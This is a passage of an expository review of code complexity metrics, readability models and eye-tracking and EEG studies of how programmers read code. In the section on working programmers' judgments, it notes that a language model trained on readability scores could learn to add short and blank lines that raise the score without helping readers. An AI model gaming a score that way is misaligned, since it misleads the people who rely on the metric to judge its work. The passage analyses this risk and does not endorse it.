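Recursion, in which a function calls itself, has the opposite problem. Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023), in *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics*, note that recursive code is usually compact, and that the difficulty comes from the recursion and not from the structure that the classic metrics count. The following function solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from peg `a` to peg `c`, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one:

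```python
def move(n, a, b, c):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, a, c, b)
        print(a, "to", c)
        move(n - 1, b, a, c)
```

For three discs, the function prints seven moves. To trace them, a reader has to follow calls within calls as the three pegs swap roles. The function's cyclomatic complexity is 2, the same as any function with a single decision. Campbell adds 1 for recursion, which brings its Cognitive Complexity to 2 as well, half the training function's score.

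Halstead's metrics do not depend on control flow, as Hao and colleagues point out. Moving `model.update(total)` inside the training function's loop would update the model after every image instead of once at the end, but the symbols would be the same, and so would the volume and effort.

The wording of names does not affect any of these scores. They would stay the same if someone replaced every name in the training function with a different letter, or called the test data `train_data` and the training data `test_data`. Feitelson gives examples of poor names that obscure what code does. One open-source function had an input called `length`, and the name did not make clear that this was the intended length of the output. Another function handled two strings and called their lengths `length` and `size`, so readers could easily confuse them.

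Hao and colleagues also recorded programmers' brain activity and found that cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity often departed from the difficulty programmers experienced.

### Are all branches equally hard?

McCabe's method gives a loop and an `if` the same weight. Others have proposed different weights, such as 2 for an `if` and 3 for a loop, but Feitelson says these came from intuition alone. In *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson tested 220 professional developers to see whether loops and `if`s should have different weights. The comparison of loops that count up and down, described earlier, was part of this experiment.

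The researchers ran the study online as a game with a countdown clock. They wrote 40 snippets and gave each developer between 11 and 15, asking which digit the code would print. Apart from seven special loops, all the snippets checked whether a number lay in any of several ranges, for example 0 to 10, 20 to 30 or 40 to 50. Since these snippets all did the same job, differences in time and errors should come from how the code expressed it.

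The table gives the results for four ways of checking three ranges. The complexity scores follow from the rules above. An `else` inside either loop would add 1 to its Cognitive Complexity.

| How the code checks the ranges | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive Complexity | Average time for correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `if` statements | 7 | 13 | 16.7 s | 18% |
| One long condition | 7 | 7 | 23.5 s | 8% |
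| Loop over a list of endpoints | 4 | 4 | 35.0 s | 45% |
| Loop that calculates the endpoints | 4 | 4 | 46.6 s | 33% |

McCabe's score and Cognitive Complexity both rate the loops among the easiest snippets, but developers found them much harder than nested `if` statements. Developers who answered both kinds of snippet correctly took an average of 40.5 seconds for a loop and 17.8 seconds for nested `if` statements. Cognitive Complexity does worse than McCabe's score here because its nesting rule gives the highest score to the nested `if` statements, which people read fastest.

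Even code built from the same parts can vary in difficulty. The researchers rewrote the long condition in three ways that used "not", and all four versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 7. The error rate was 8 percent for the plain version and 36 percent for the worst of the others, which listed everything outside the ranges and put a single "not" in front. Participants were no slower on another version with "not" than on the plain one, and their error rate was not significantly higher.

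Feitelson suggests counting a loop as twice an `if`, as a first estimate. That number calls for caution because the task was to predict output, and a reader may have to go through a loop several times to do so but needs to check each `if` only once. Some of the extra time may therefore reflect the number of steps rather than the difficulty of seeing what the code is for. Ajami and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 100. An experienced programmer recognises it immediately and can calculate the answer, 5,050, without stepping through the loop. Most loops in code that trains models also follow familiar patterns, so the penalty for an expert reader could be much smaller.

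### Do the scores measure anything besides length?

Critics have long objected that complexity metrics mostly measure code length. Feitelson reports that several studies found a very strong correlation between McCabe's cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. If that is right, a team could count lines instead. Campbell accepts the objection for entire applications and gives it as one reason for replacing McCabe's metric.

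Others reply that the correlation comes largely from adding up scores over large amounts of code. Suppose that functions average 20 lines and a score of 5, but that 20-line functions score anywhere from 1 to 12. A file with 10 functions will have about 200 lines and a total score near 50, and a file with 100 functions about 2,000 lines and a total near 500. The totals rise together even though a single function's length is a poor guide to its score. Feitelson cites a study of a large collection of Java methods in which cyclomatic complexity varied widely among methods of similar length. The metric therefore adds some information beyond length when a reviewer looks at one function at a time, but much less when a manager compares entire projects.

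Combining several metrics does not necessarily solve the problem. The Maintainability Index combines lines of code with Halstead's and McCabe's metrics, but it largely measures length. According to the software engineering blog Shape of Code, Halstead's part contributes about a third as much to the result as lines of code, and McCabe's less than a tenth as much.

Length is an unreliable guide to difficulty. In the experiment by Ajami and colleagues, code for three ranges took 21 lines as nested `if` statements and 5 as a single long condition. Developers who answered both correctly were no slower on the longer version, and the researchers concluded that the concern about length is overrated. The error rates support that conclusion less well, because developers got the longer version wrong about twice as often. The researchers' test could not have found this difference significant, since it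 checked only whether the shorter version produced more errors.

Repetitive code is a clearer counterexample. Feitelson describes two versions of a function that replaces each pixel of an image with the median of the pixels around it. Pixels at the edge have fewer neighbours, so one version checks for each neighbour in turn, using nearly the same lines each time. It has 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18. The other version first copies the image into a larger one with an empty border, and has 33 lines and a complexity of 13. Readers answered questions about the longer version faster and rated it easier.

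The likely reason is that someone who has understood the first check can skim the others. When 20 students read such code in front of an eye tracker, the time they spent on each repetition was about 40 percent less than on the one before. Feitelson therefore suggests discounting repeated code. If one block has complexity *C*, then *k* copies of it would have

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} 0.6^{\,i-1}\,C$$

With this discount, eight copies would count as about 2.5 blocks. Feitelson does not regard the discount as final, and a tool that applied it would first need a test for whether two blocks are similar enough for a reader to skim the second.

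## Readability models trained on human ratings

For the complexity metrics above, a researcher decides what to count and how much weight to give it. Readability models take the weights from data instead. Researchers ask people to rate many pieces of code, then fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings from features of the text. Buse and Weimer built the first general model of this kind. They took the idea from formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how hard English prose is to read.

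### Buse and Weimer's model

Buse and Weimer took 100 snippets, averaging 7.7 lines, from five open-source Java projects. Each snippet contained exactly three simple statements, such as assignments or function calls, plus any surrounding comments, blank lines and headers. Each of 120 students rated every snippet from 1 (less readable) to 5 (more readable). More than half of the students were in their second year at the University of Virginia. Buse and Weimer gave them no criteria because they wanted unguided opinions.

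The snippets were kept short to exclude context and complexity. None spanned two methods, and the students did not know what the surrounding program was for. This makes it easier to tell which line-by-line details go with high ratings, but it also means the ratings contain almost no information about what usually makes a program hard to follow, such as how its parts interact.

Buse and Weimer computed 25 surface features for each snippet. Most were averages or maximums per line, for example of line length, indentation, or the number of names, commas, loops and comments. They also averaged each snippet's 120 ratings. The averages fell into two clusters, so they labeled snippets below 3.14 "less readable" and the rest "more readable". They then trained ten kinds of classifier to predict the label from the features. They trained each one on nine-tenths of the snippets and tested it on the remaining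 tenth, repeating this until every snippet had been tested. The best classifiers got 75 to 80 percent right, compared with about half for guessing. Later models have been more accurate.

The paper also describes the model as "better than a human on average" at predicting readability judgments. One of the classifiers gives a probability that a snippet is readable, and these probabilities had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the students' average ratings. A typical student's own ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the same averages. But the students were giving their own opinions, not trying to predict the average, while the researchers had fitted the model to that average.

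The strongest predictors were the number of names per line and line length. Code with more names per line or longer lines got lower ratings, and code with more blank lines got higher ones. Comments were only a third as predictive as the strongest feature, possibly because programmers tend to comment code that was already hard to read. The average length of names did not predict ratings. But in the experiment by Hofmeister and colleagues, developers found defects fastest when names were whole words, so people may not give the highest ratings to the code that helps them most.

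Buse and Weimer warn against using these weights as advice. Adding five blank lines after every line of code would raise the score without necessarily making the code easier to read. The data leak in the training function described earlier would, if anything, also raise the score, because `test_data` is one character shorter than `train_data`.

### What later models added

Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011), in *A Simpler Model of Software Readability*, objected that 25 features are too many for 100 snippets, since a common rule of thumb asks for 10 to 20 examples per feature. They also found that several features were not independent of the snippet's size, as Buse and Weimer had intended. For example, the number of times the most frequent character occurred had a correlation of 0.84 with the total number of characters. Their own model has three variables:

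$$z = 8.87 - 0.033\,V + 0.40\,L - 1.5\,H \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *V* is Halstead's volume, *L* is the number of lines, and *p* is the estimated probability that the snippet is readable. *H* is the entropy of the snippet's characters, which is higher when the text uses many different characters about equally often:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. More symbols lower the score, but spreading the same symbols over more lines raises it. This makes the formula easy to exploit. Ten extra blank lines add 4 to *z*, which is enough to move a snippet from 12 percent to 88 percent, apart from a small change in entropy.

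Posnett and colleagues found that their three-variable model classified Buse and Weimer's snippets more accurately than the 25-feature model did. They then ran both models on Lucene, a Java search library. Buse and Weimer's model classified every function longer than about 200 lines as less readable. The three-variable model still separated long functions into readable and unreadable ones, but it classified only one class of more than 250 lines as readable. Nobody had rated the Lucene code, so it's unclear how many of these classifications were right. The three-variable formula was derived from Java snippets of 4 to 11 lines and can give odd results on other code. For example, it would give the 12-line Python training function, which has a volume of 421, a readability score well under 1 percent.

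Dorn's *A General Software Readability Model* addressed the narrow range of code and raters. Dorn collected 76,741 ratings from 5,468 people, recruited mainly through an online programming course and Reddit. At least 1,800 of them had more than a year's industry experience. The participants rated 360 samples of about 10, 30 or 50 lines in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors, and each person saw 20 samples.

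Dorn's new features describe how code looks on a screen. For some, Dorn treated a property such as indentation as a wave that rises and falls from line to line, and used a Fourier transform to split it into simpler waves. Code with a regular pattern needs fewer of these waves than irregular code. For other features, Dorn coloured each kind of symbol, as a code editor does, and measured how much of the area each colour covered. Dorn also counted symbols that line up in columns and names that contain English words.

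Seven features remained in the final model, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the average ratings. Scores from Buse and Weimer's published model had a correlation of only 0.31 on the same samples. Their model gave 94 percent to a CUDA sample that was largely disabled code, though two-thirds of raters had marked the sample 1 or 2. It gave 0 percent to a tidy Python sample that two-thirds had marked 4 or 5.

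Most of this gap came from the training data, not the features. When Dorn retrained a model on the new ratings using only Buse and Weimer's features, it did 5 percent worse than the new model overall, but 16 to 26 percent worse within a single language. The weights learned from Virginia students reading short Java snippets did not carry over to other code and other people.

None of these models takes much account of what names and comments mean. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2017), in *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability*, added seven measures of wording. One is the overlap between the words in a method's comments and the words in its names:

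$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{words in both}}{\text{words in either}}$$

If a method's names contain the words "load", "user" and "name", and its comment is "Finds the name of the user", the consistency is 0.5, because two of the four distinct words appear in both places, ignoring "the" and "of". It would still be 0.5 if the comment were "Deletes the name of the user", because the measure compares only vocabulary and can't detect a false comment.

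Other measures are based on whether the words in names are in a dictionary, how many meanings they have and how specific they are. The most useful of the seven was a Flesch score for the comments, which depends only on sentence and word length.

Scalabrino and colleagues also collected new ratings, this time of whole methods, because many earlier snippets broke off in the middle of a block. They selected 200 varied Java methods of 10 to 50 lines and invited 30 students to rate them, nine of whom finished. They then retrained a classifier with each group's features on each set of ratings. The table shows the share of code each classifier labelled correctly.

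| Ratings | Buse and Weimer's features | Posnett's | Dorn's | Wording only | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Java snippets, 120 students | 81.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| 360 samples in three languages, 5,468 people | 78.6% | 72.8% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| 200 Java methods, 9 students | 72.5% | 66.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% |

In this comparison, Posnett's three variables no longer beat Buse and Weimer's features on any of the three sets. Combining all the features worked best, but for the first set, which has 100 snippets, that result depends on the learning method. Buse and Weimer's features alone did better than the full combination on that set with three of the four other methods that Scalabrino and colleagues tried.

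Neural networks removed the need to choose features by hand. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) describes a network by Mi and colleagues that processes code as an image, a grid of characters and a sequence of words. It reached an average accuracy of 85.3 percent on data from the three earlier collections, 3.5 to 13.8 percent better than older methods, but nobody can tell which properties of the code produce a given score.

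These accuracies have risen only slightly since Buse and Weimer's 80 percent. They all measure how often a model correctly classifies code as above or below a cutoff in people's average ratings.

### How far raters agree

An average readability rating can hide wide disagreement among raters. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* that some of Buse and Weimer's students gave one four-line snippet the highest possible rating and others gave it the lowest. The snippet copies `jj_scanpos` into `xsp`, runs two checks, one inside the other, and ends before the closing bracket.

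Vitale and colleagues suspect that some students liked how short the snippet was, while others minded the missing indentation and the obscure names. The same four lines have few symbols, so their low average rating did not fit Posnett and colleagues' model, and they could not explain why.

Shape of Code's *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students* reanalyzes the same data and finds that agreement between students was low, though it rose with experience. The average Spearman correlation between two students in the same year was about 0.2 for first-years, 0.34 for second-years and 0.37 for third- and fourth-years.

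Individual students predict each other's ratings poorly, but the average rankings of different years agree more closely, with a Kendall's tau between 0.63 and 0.82. Buse and Weimer's model had a tau of 0.53 with the overall average, so one group of students appears to predict another group's average better than the model does.

This happens because each rating mixes something that most people share, such as a dislike of very long lines, with personal taste and passing mood. Averaging many ratings cancels most of the personal part and keeps the shared part. A common index of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, makes the effect visible. For *k* raters whose ratings have an average correlation of *r* with one another, it is approximately

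$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Scalabrino and colleagues report an alpha of 0.96 for Buse and Weimer's ratings. This means that another 120 similar students would produce much the same averages, though any two of them might disagree. With 120 raters, the formula gives 0.96 even when the average correlation between two people is only 0.17.

The same reasoning explains how a model can be "better than a human". Each student's ratings reflect personal taste as well as shared preferences, and averaging removes most of the personal taste. A model fitted to the averages will therefore match them better than most individual students do, provided it captures a reasonable part of the shared preferences.

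### New raters and individual readers

An individual overseer may have little in common with a class of students. Dorn's data show that preferences vary with experience and programming language. White space helped to predict the ratings of people with at least five years in industry, but not those of students with little industry experience. Long lines lowered ratings across the full set of samples, but line length was not a predictor in the model for Python alone, where the number of names per line mattered most.

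Sergeyuk and colleagues tested the models against working programmers' judgments of AI-written code, to see whether a readability model could stand in for human judgment in training a language model to write clearer code. They first interviewed 15 developers using the repertory grid technique, a method from psychology that asks people to compare items and explain how they differ, and identified 12 aspects of code that developers associate with readability. Then 390 Java programmers assessed 120 short programs on these aspects. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, an older model, had written the programs as solutions to small puzzles.

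Programmers and readability models both tended to favor code that was concise and ran correctly, but the models' scores correlated only weakly with the programmers' evaluations. The programmers also agreed little among themselves. No single score can match people who disagree, so the weak correlation can't be blamed entirely on the models. Still, the models' scores are a poor basis for training. A language model rewarded for higher scores could learn to write short lines and add many blank ones, whether or not these help developers read its code.

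One possible remedy, which Buse and Weimer had suggested, is to predict a particular reader's opinion. Vitale and colleagues tried this with the ratings from Buse and Weimer's 120 students and Scalabrino's nine. They labeled scores of 1 and 2 "unreadable", 3 "neutral", and 4 and 5 "readable". For each student, they trained Scalabrino's model on the labels that most of the other students had chosen and checked its predictions against that student's own labels.

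This general model was right 64 percent of the time on one set of ratings and 47 percent on the other. A model that always predicted the majority's label correctly would have done only slightly better, so any large improvement would have to come from learning how each person differs from the rest.

A real developer would probably agree to rate only a handful of snippets, so Vitale and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model, just a few examples. Its personalised predictions were worse than the general model's. A newer language model might do better, but no model could fix a problem the researchers found in the ratings themselves. They looked for pairs of ratings in which the same student had scored two snippets differently and nothing in the code could explain why. They estimated that about 32 percent of the ratings in Buse and Weimer's data and 23 percent in Scalabrino's might contradict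 the same student's other ratings.

These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment of what counts as a good reason. Showing students the same snippet twice would have been a more direct check, but, as Shape of Code notes, Buse and Weimer's study included no repeats. The students were also still learning to program, and their opinions may have changed over the 100 snippets. Vitale and colleagues conclude that researchers need new ratings, collected with a more objective procedure, before they can tell whether personal models work.

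### Readability scores and defect warnings

Because opinions are an uncertain standard, researchers have also compared readability scores with signs of faulty code. Most of these studies use FindBugs, which searches compiled Java programs for patterns that often indicate a mistake.

Buse and Weimer ran their model on 15 programs totaling more than 2 million lines. They compared equal numbers of functions with and without a FindBugs warning. Of the functions that the model classed as less readable, 90 percent had a warning. But the model classed only 48 percent of the functions with warnings as less readable. For functions that developers had last changed to fix a bug, the corresponding figures were 92 and 51 percent.

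Dorn found the same tendency across ten Java programs, where an average of 13.1 percent of methods with low readability scores had a warning, compared with 8.5 percent of those with high scores. Dorn's headline figure, that less readable methods are 2.24 times as likely to have a warning, is the average of the programs' separate ratios. In two programs, the more readable methods had warnings more often.

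Scalabrino and colleagues repeated the test on 20 programs with 103,000 methods. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen method with a warning gets a worse readability score than a randomly chosen method without one. Random scores would give 50 percent. Buse and Weimer's original model reached 72 percent on average, and the model with all the features combined reached 77 percent. The combined model, which predicts people's ratings better, also predicts warnings somewhat better, which suggests that the ratings reflect something real about the code.

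It is unclear why code with low readability scores tends to contain more mistakes. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that mistakes survive longer in unreadable code because developers don't notice them. Their example is a 66-line method that creates a list and updates it in four places, although the list has no effect on the result. Length may also explain the link, since long methods have more room for mistakes and Posnett and colleagues had shown that readability models tend to give long code low scores. The studies did not compare methods of equal length, so they cannot separate these two explanations. Difficult tasks could also produce both messy code and more mistakes.

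These comparisons relate predictions of how people would rate a method to a tool's warnings that the method may contain a fault. None of them had people read the method and show that they understood it. Scalabrino later tested metrics against understanding itself and concluded that it is "still not possible" to assess understandability automatically.

The warnings also include a type of problem that readability models miss almost entirely. For warnings about code that an attacker could exploit, the combined model did no better than chance, at 47 percent. Many of them concern very short methods like this one, from a class that stores an encryption key:

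```java
public byte[] getKey()
{
    return key;
}
```

The `getKey` method is very readable, but any code that calls it can change the key, because `key` is an array and Java returns the stored array itself, not a copy. Readers who know this rule will see the risk at once, but others could rate the method 5 out of 5 and approve it.

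## Eye tracking and brain measurement of people reading code

Eye trackers and brain recordings collect data while people read code, so they can show where in the code people spend effort, and when. Ratings and test answers come after the reading and usually give one result for a whole snippet. Unlike ratings, eye tracking and brain data also don't depend on readers' opinions, which can shift when readers see an invented score next to the code.

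### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker is a camera, usually mounted below the screen, that estimates many times a second which point a person is looking at. Software divides these points into fixations, during which the eye stays nearly still, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. As Peitek explains in *A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension* (2022), a fixation typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds, and people can take in detail only during fixations. Researchers call a jump back to earlier code a regression. It may mean that the reader missed something or is just following a loop back to its start.

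Many trackers also record the size of the pupil, which widens with mental effort. In an early experiment that Peitek describes, people's pupils grew wider the more digits they had to remember. Pupils also respond to light, so researchers have to keep the lighting constant.

To find out what someone was reading, researchers match each point where the person looked on the screen to a place in the code. Lines of code sit close together, so a small vertical error can put a fixation on the wrong line, and accuracy tends to get worse during a session. In *Empirical Analysis of Eye Movements during Code Reading*, Busjahn (2021) developed a correction for such errors.

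People also see a little to the side of the point they are looking at, so Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026), in *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, counted fixations on whole lines instead of single words. Their 22 participants, mostly undergraduates, read TypeScript code with and without type annotations, which state what kind of value a variable holds. Participants did not look at the relevant lines more often when the annotations were there. They may still have read the annotations, since someone already looking at a line can take in a short annotation without an extra fixation.

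A finer method links each fixation to the code's syntax. In *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements*, Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka (2026) converted screen positions into line and column numbers, then looked up the word at each position in a syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from code. This lets researchers treat a glance at `i++` as a glance at the update part of a loop and compare such glances across programs.

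None of these measures has a fixed meaning. A long fixation may come from difficulty, interest or confusion, and Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, warn that the same pattern can reflect different mental processes depending on the task. In their experiment, 53 people read three short Java programs, one shown all at once, one character by character, and one in meaningful pieces that began with the outline of each structure. People made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared gradually. Su and colleagues suggest that the longer fixations in the version with meaningful pieces may indicate deeper processing, but they could also occur because people waiting for the next piece of code have fewer places to look.

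### Do experts read code in a different order?

The best-known finding from eye tracking is that experts read code less linearly than novices do. In 2015, Busjahn's team recorded 14 students on a beginners' Java course and 6 professional programmers. They measured how often the eyes moved linearly, meaning along a line or down the page as in ordinary reading. About 80 percent of the novices' eye movements were linear when they read English and 70 percent when they read code, compared with 60 percent for the professionals reading code.

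However, only two snippets went to both groups, and the professionals' snippets were harder, so the code itself could explain the gap. Peachock's team repeated the study with 33 students, who also read code less linearly than English. The more advanced students read code no differently from the novices, but these "experts" were still undergraduates, so the result is a weak test of the original claim.

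Peitek's team then ran a replication, *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* (2020), in which 12 novices and 19 more experienced students worked from the same set of ten snippets. They also measured how far the code itself makes a reader jump around. When one method calls another, someone following the program has to move from the line with the call to the line where the called method begins. The team added up these distances and divided by the average length of a method:

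$$i = \frac{\text{total distance of jumps, in lines}}{\text{average method length, in lines}}$$

One snippet has two methods, of 7 and 4 lines, which average 5.5 lines. Its only call goes from line 11 to line 2, a jump of 9 lines, so *i* is 9 / 5.5, or 1.64. The least linear snippet scored 20.

More experienced readers moved their eyes up and down the page more than novices did, which partly supports Busjahn's finding. But the layout of the code had a stronger influence and affected every measure of eye movement. Peitek adds that the less linear snippets also tended to be more complex, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of linearity and complexity. An observer therefore can't tell from jumping eye movements alone whether the reader is an expert or the code is scattered.

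### Different gaze, same understanding

Scattered code did not necessarily lead to wrong answers. In the same replication, all 20 people who read the least linear snippet with its normal names worked out its output correctly, while only 5 of 21 did so for a sorting program with an *i* of 3.24. Because the programs differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout, but it does show that the amount of jumping is a poor predictor of success.

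Su and colleagues describe a study by Park's team that varied the background styling in a code editor while keeping the code the same. The styling changed where novices looked but made no significant difference to their comprehension. Su and colleagues also cite studies that found differences in eye movements without significant differences in response time or accuracy. A tool that guides an overseer's eyes to the right lines may therefore not improve the overseer's understanding.

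Horikawa and colleagues looked for gaze patterns that distinguish success from failure. They reused recordings of students aged 19 to 21 who had 150 seconds to read a Java program and answer a question about it, such as what value a variable has when a certain line runs for the second time. After they discarded faulty recordings, they had 119 successful and 81 unsuccessful attempts.

Horikawa and colleagues divided the first line of each `for` loop into the part that sets the starting value, the condition for continuing, and the update after each pass. Eye movements from the update to the condition had an average frequency score of 0.43 in successful attempts and 0.31 in unsuccessful ones. The patterns more common in unsuccessful attempts never included the update. The researchers suggest that successful readers understood the loop better because they checked how it changes from pass to pass.

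The programs may explain the difference. Half were easy and half were hard. The easy ones accounted for 84 of the 119 successes, and the hard ones for 69 of the 81 failures. Nobody succeeded on the Tower of Hanoi. Successful and unsuccessful readers were therefore mostly looking at different loops.

The study's other main result has the same problem. In programs with three methods, successful readers looked from the main method to the one labelled "method 2" more often than unsuccessful readers did. In two of these four programs, the main method calls method 2 directly, and those two programs account for 8 of the 11 successes but only 17 of the 40 failures. To show that a reading strategy helps, researchers would have to compare people who succeeded with people who failed on the same program.

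### Three ways to measure the brain

Researchers have used three main techniques to record brain activity during code reading:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a large magnetic scanner to detect changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity by several seconds.
- Near-infrared measurement shines light into the head and detects the same changes in blood oxygen from the light that comes back.
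- Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the faint voltages that large groups of brain cells produce when they fire together.

fMRI shows most precisely where activity occurs, while EEG follows it from moment to moment. Near-infrared equipment is less common in this research, though Flint and colleagues cite one team that combined it with eye tracking to relate readers' mental effort to particular names in Java code.

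Researchers use all three techniques to estimate cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes. In EEG, they often use the ratio of theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) to alpha waves (8 to 13), because theta tends to rise and alpha to fall as people work harder. But Peitek describes an experiment with only eight people in which both theta and alpha rose when the code contained atoms of confusion, the tiny misleading patterns discussed earlier.

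### Complexity metrics in the scanner

In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (2021), Peitek, Apel and colleagues used fMRI to test whether complexity metrics correspond to brain activity. Nineteen students lay in a scanner and read 16 Java snippets, with up to 60 seconds to work out what each would print. In a control task, they looked at code and clicked whenever they saw an opening bracket. Comparing the two tasks separates the brain activity involved in understanding code from that involved in merely looking at it.

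The researchers also examined the default mode network, a group of brain areas that is active when the mind wanders and less active when people concentrate. Lower activity indicates higher cognitive load. After the scan, participants sorted the snippets into piles by difficulty.

The table gives Kendall's tau across the snippets, as Peitek reports it. A negative number in the third column means that activity in the network fell as the score rose.

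| Score | Area for attention and working memory | Area for the meaning of words and symbols | Part of the default mode network | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 0.26 | 0.43 | -0.39 | -0.46 |
| Halstead | 0.38 | 0.32 | -0.42 | -0.45 |
| DepDegree | 0.32 | 0.41 | -0.29 | -0.41 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | -0.09 |
| Readers' own difficulty ratings | 0.20 | 0.18 | -0.69 | -0.77 |

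Cyclomatic complexity was unrelated to any of these measures. For example, two snippets both had a score of 7. Everyone solved the one that checked for a hurricane, in 22 seconds on average, but only 32 percent solved the one that searched for one piece of text inside another, and they needed 50 seconds. SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity did slightly better, with a tau between 0.04 and 0.30 for the four brain areas that were more active during comprehension.

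Size, vocabulary and data dependencies correlated only moderately with brain activity. With 16 snippets, a tau of about 0.37 or more in either direction occurs by chance roughly one time in twenty, so several correlations in the table could be coincidental. The snippets' cyclomatic complexity scores ranged only from 3 to 8, below the usual limit of 10. The metric might correlate more strongly with brain activity for code with more extreme scores, but the researchers could use only code that fitted on one screen and people could understand within a minute.

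Readers' own ratings were the cheapest measure to collect and correlated most strongly with correctness, with a tau of -0.77, compared with 0.71 for the best brain area. But participants gave the ratings after attempting the snippets, so they knew where they had struggled. Also, by Peitek's description, they pressed a button in the scanner to indicate whether they could work out the output, so "correct" may partly reflect their own opinion.

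Brain activity also depends on the reader. In another scanner study, Peitek found that people used the same brain areas whether they recognised what code did from meaningful names or worked it out line by line, but those areas were less active when they could rely on the names. A re-analysis of older scans showed weaker activity in students who said they knew Java well, whereas general programming experience made no clear difference. If that holds for larger groups, an expert programmer who is new to a language or library may have to work as hard as a beginner.

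### Complexity metrics and EEG

Hao and colleagues combined EEG with eye tracking to measure cognitive load in individual parts of a program. Their 27 participants were students, researchers and professionals. Each had up to ten minutes to understand each of three Java programs, and then explained what the program did and how it worked. The researchers scored these explanations from 0 to 6, and participants rated the mental demand on the same scale.

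| Program | Highest cyclomatic complexity of a function | Mental demand | EEG load | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the numbers within a range | 5 | 1.8 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Multiplies two long numbers | 7 | 4.7 | 94 | 2.6 |
| Searches for objects in three dimensions | 22 | 4.9 | 123 | 2.7 |

The eye tracker showed which part of the code a person was reading at each moment, so the researchers could assign the EEG signal to that part. They divided the programs into 29 regions, some inside others, and compared each region's load with its metric scores. The two most widely used metrics often gave lower scores to code with a higher load. A function that converts text into digits scored 4 on both cyclomatic and Cognitive Complexity and had a load of 25.5, while the function that counts numbers within a range scored 5 on both and had a load of 14.4.

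Larger mismatches occurred inside functions. The inner loop of the multiplication program contains four short statements that multiply one digit by another, add the product to the value already stored at that position, keep the last digit and carry the rest. The code for the carry is only `temp /= 10`, so readers have to work out its purpose. The region has a Cognitive Complexity of only 2, because it consists of one loop inside another, but its load was 33. By contrast, `if (c < mc) mc = c;` in the third program scores 6 because it lies inside several loops, but its load was 0.6. The line keeps the smaller of two numbers, which a reader can see without following the loops around it.

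Across the regions, Cognitive Complexity had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with load, compared with 0.90 for Halstead's effort. Hao and colleagues conclude that control-flow metrics should take account of data, such as the number of variables a reader must keep in mind. The way they calculated load makes this conclusion less secure. Leaving out the scaling, the load of a region is

$$\text{load} = \int \left(\frac{\theta + \beta}{\alpha} + \frac{\theta}{\alpha}\right) dt$$

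where the Greek letters stand for the strength of different brain waves and the integral covers all the time spent looking at the region. Someone who looks at a region for 10 seconds with an average signal of 2 gets a load of 20. Someone who looks for 40 seconds with a signal of 1 gets 40, although that person was working half as hard at any moment.

Load in this sense is therefore largely a measure of time. It had a correlation of 0.99 with reading time for whole programs, and 0.96 with the number of return visits for regions. Longer regions also take longer to read, which favours any metric that grows with length. Ranking the same regions by their number of lines gives a correlation of about 0.88, almost as high as for Halstead's effort. Hao and colleagues see the close match with return visits as a reason to replace EEG with a simple eye tracker. These correlations also suggest that the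 EEG added little information beyond reading time.

### When load stops rising

The third program's cyclomatic complexity was three times the second's, yet participants found the two about equally demanding. Hao and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that once code is hard enough, added complexity no longer increases the effort people feel. They recommend that metrics level off in the same way.

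Medeiros, Couceiro and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result in *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*. They trained a classifier on EEG signals from 26 people to identify whether they were reading ordinary text or one of three Java programs. It recognised the text and the easy program well but confused the two harder programs with each other about half the time. The equipment, procedure and participants' ages closely match those in Hao and colleagues' study, so the two papers probably share many recordings and don't count as independent evidence.

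A simpler possible explanation for the levelling-off is that the two harder programs were equally difficult. Participants understood them about equally well, scoring 2.6 and 2.7, and the cyclomatic score is the only evidence that one was harder. Everyone also read the programs in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results for the third.

Some participants gave up. One read the multiplication program carefully for about 220 seconds, then spent much of the remaining time moving quickly over the code in no consistent pattern. A measure based on total viewing time would count that time as effort to understand. To an overseer, low or level effort could therefore mean either that the code is clear or that it has become too hard to follow.

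### Predicting difficulty and expertise

Several teams have trained models to infer properties of the reader or the code from these signals. Medeiros and colleagues review the earlier attempts, most of which report an F-measure, a score that is high only if a model detects most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. One team, studying 15 programmers, predicted difficulty with an F-measure of 57 percent from EEG alone and 68 percent after adding eye tracking and skin conductance. Another team, with 38 participants, reached 67 percent for difficulty and 97 percent for telling novices from experts. That team did not specify which features of the EEG signal it used, so others can't easily check the 97 percent figure.

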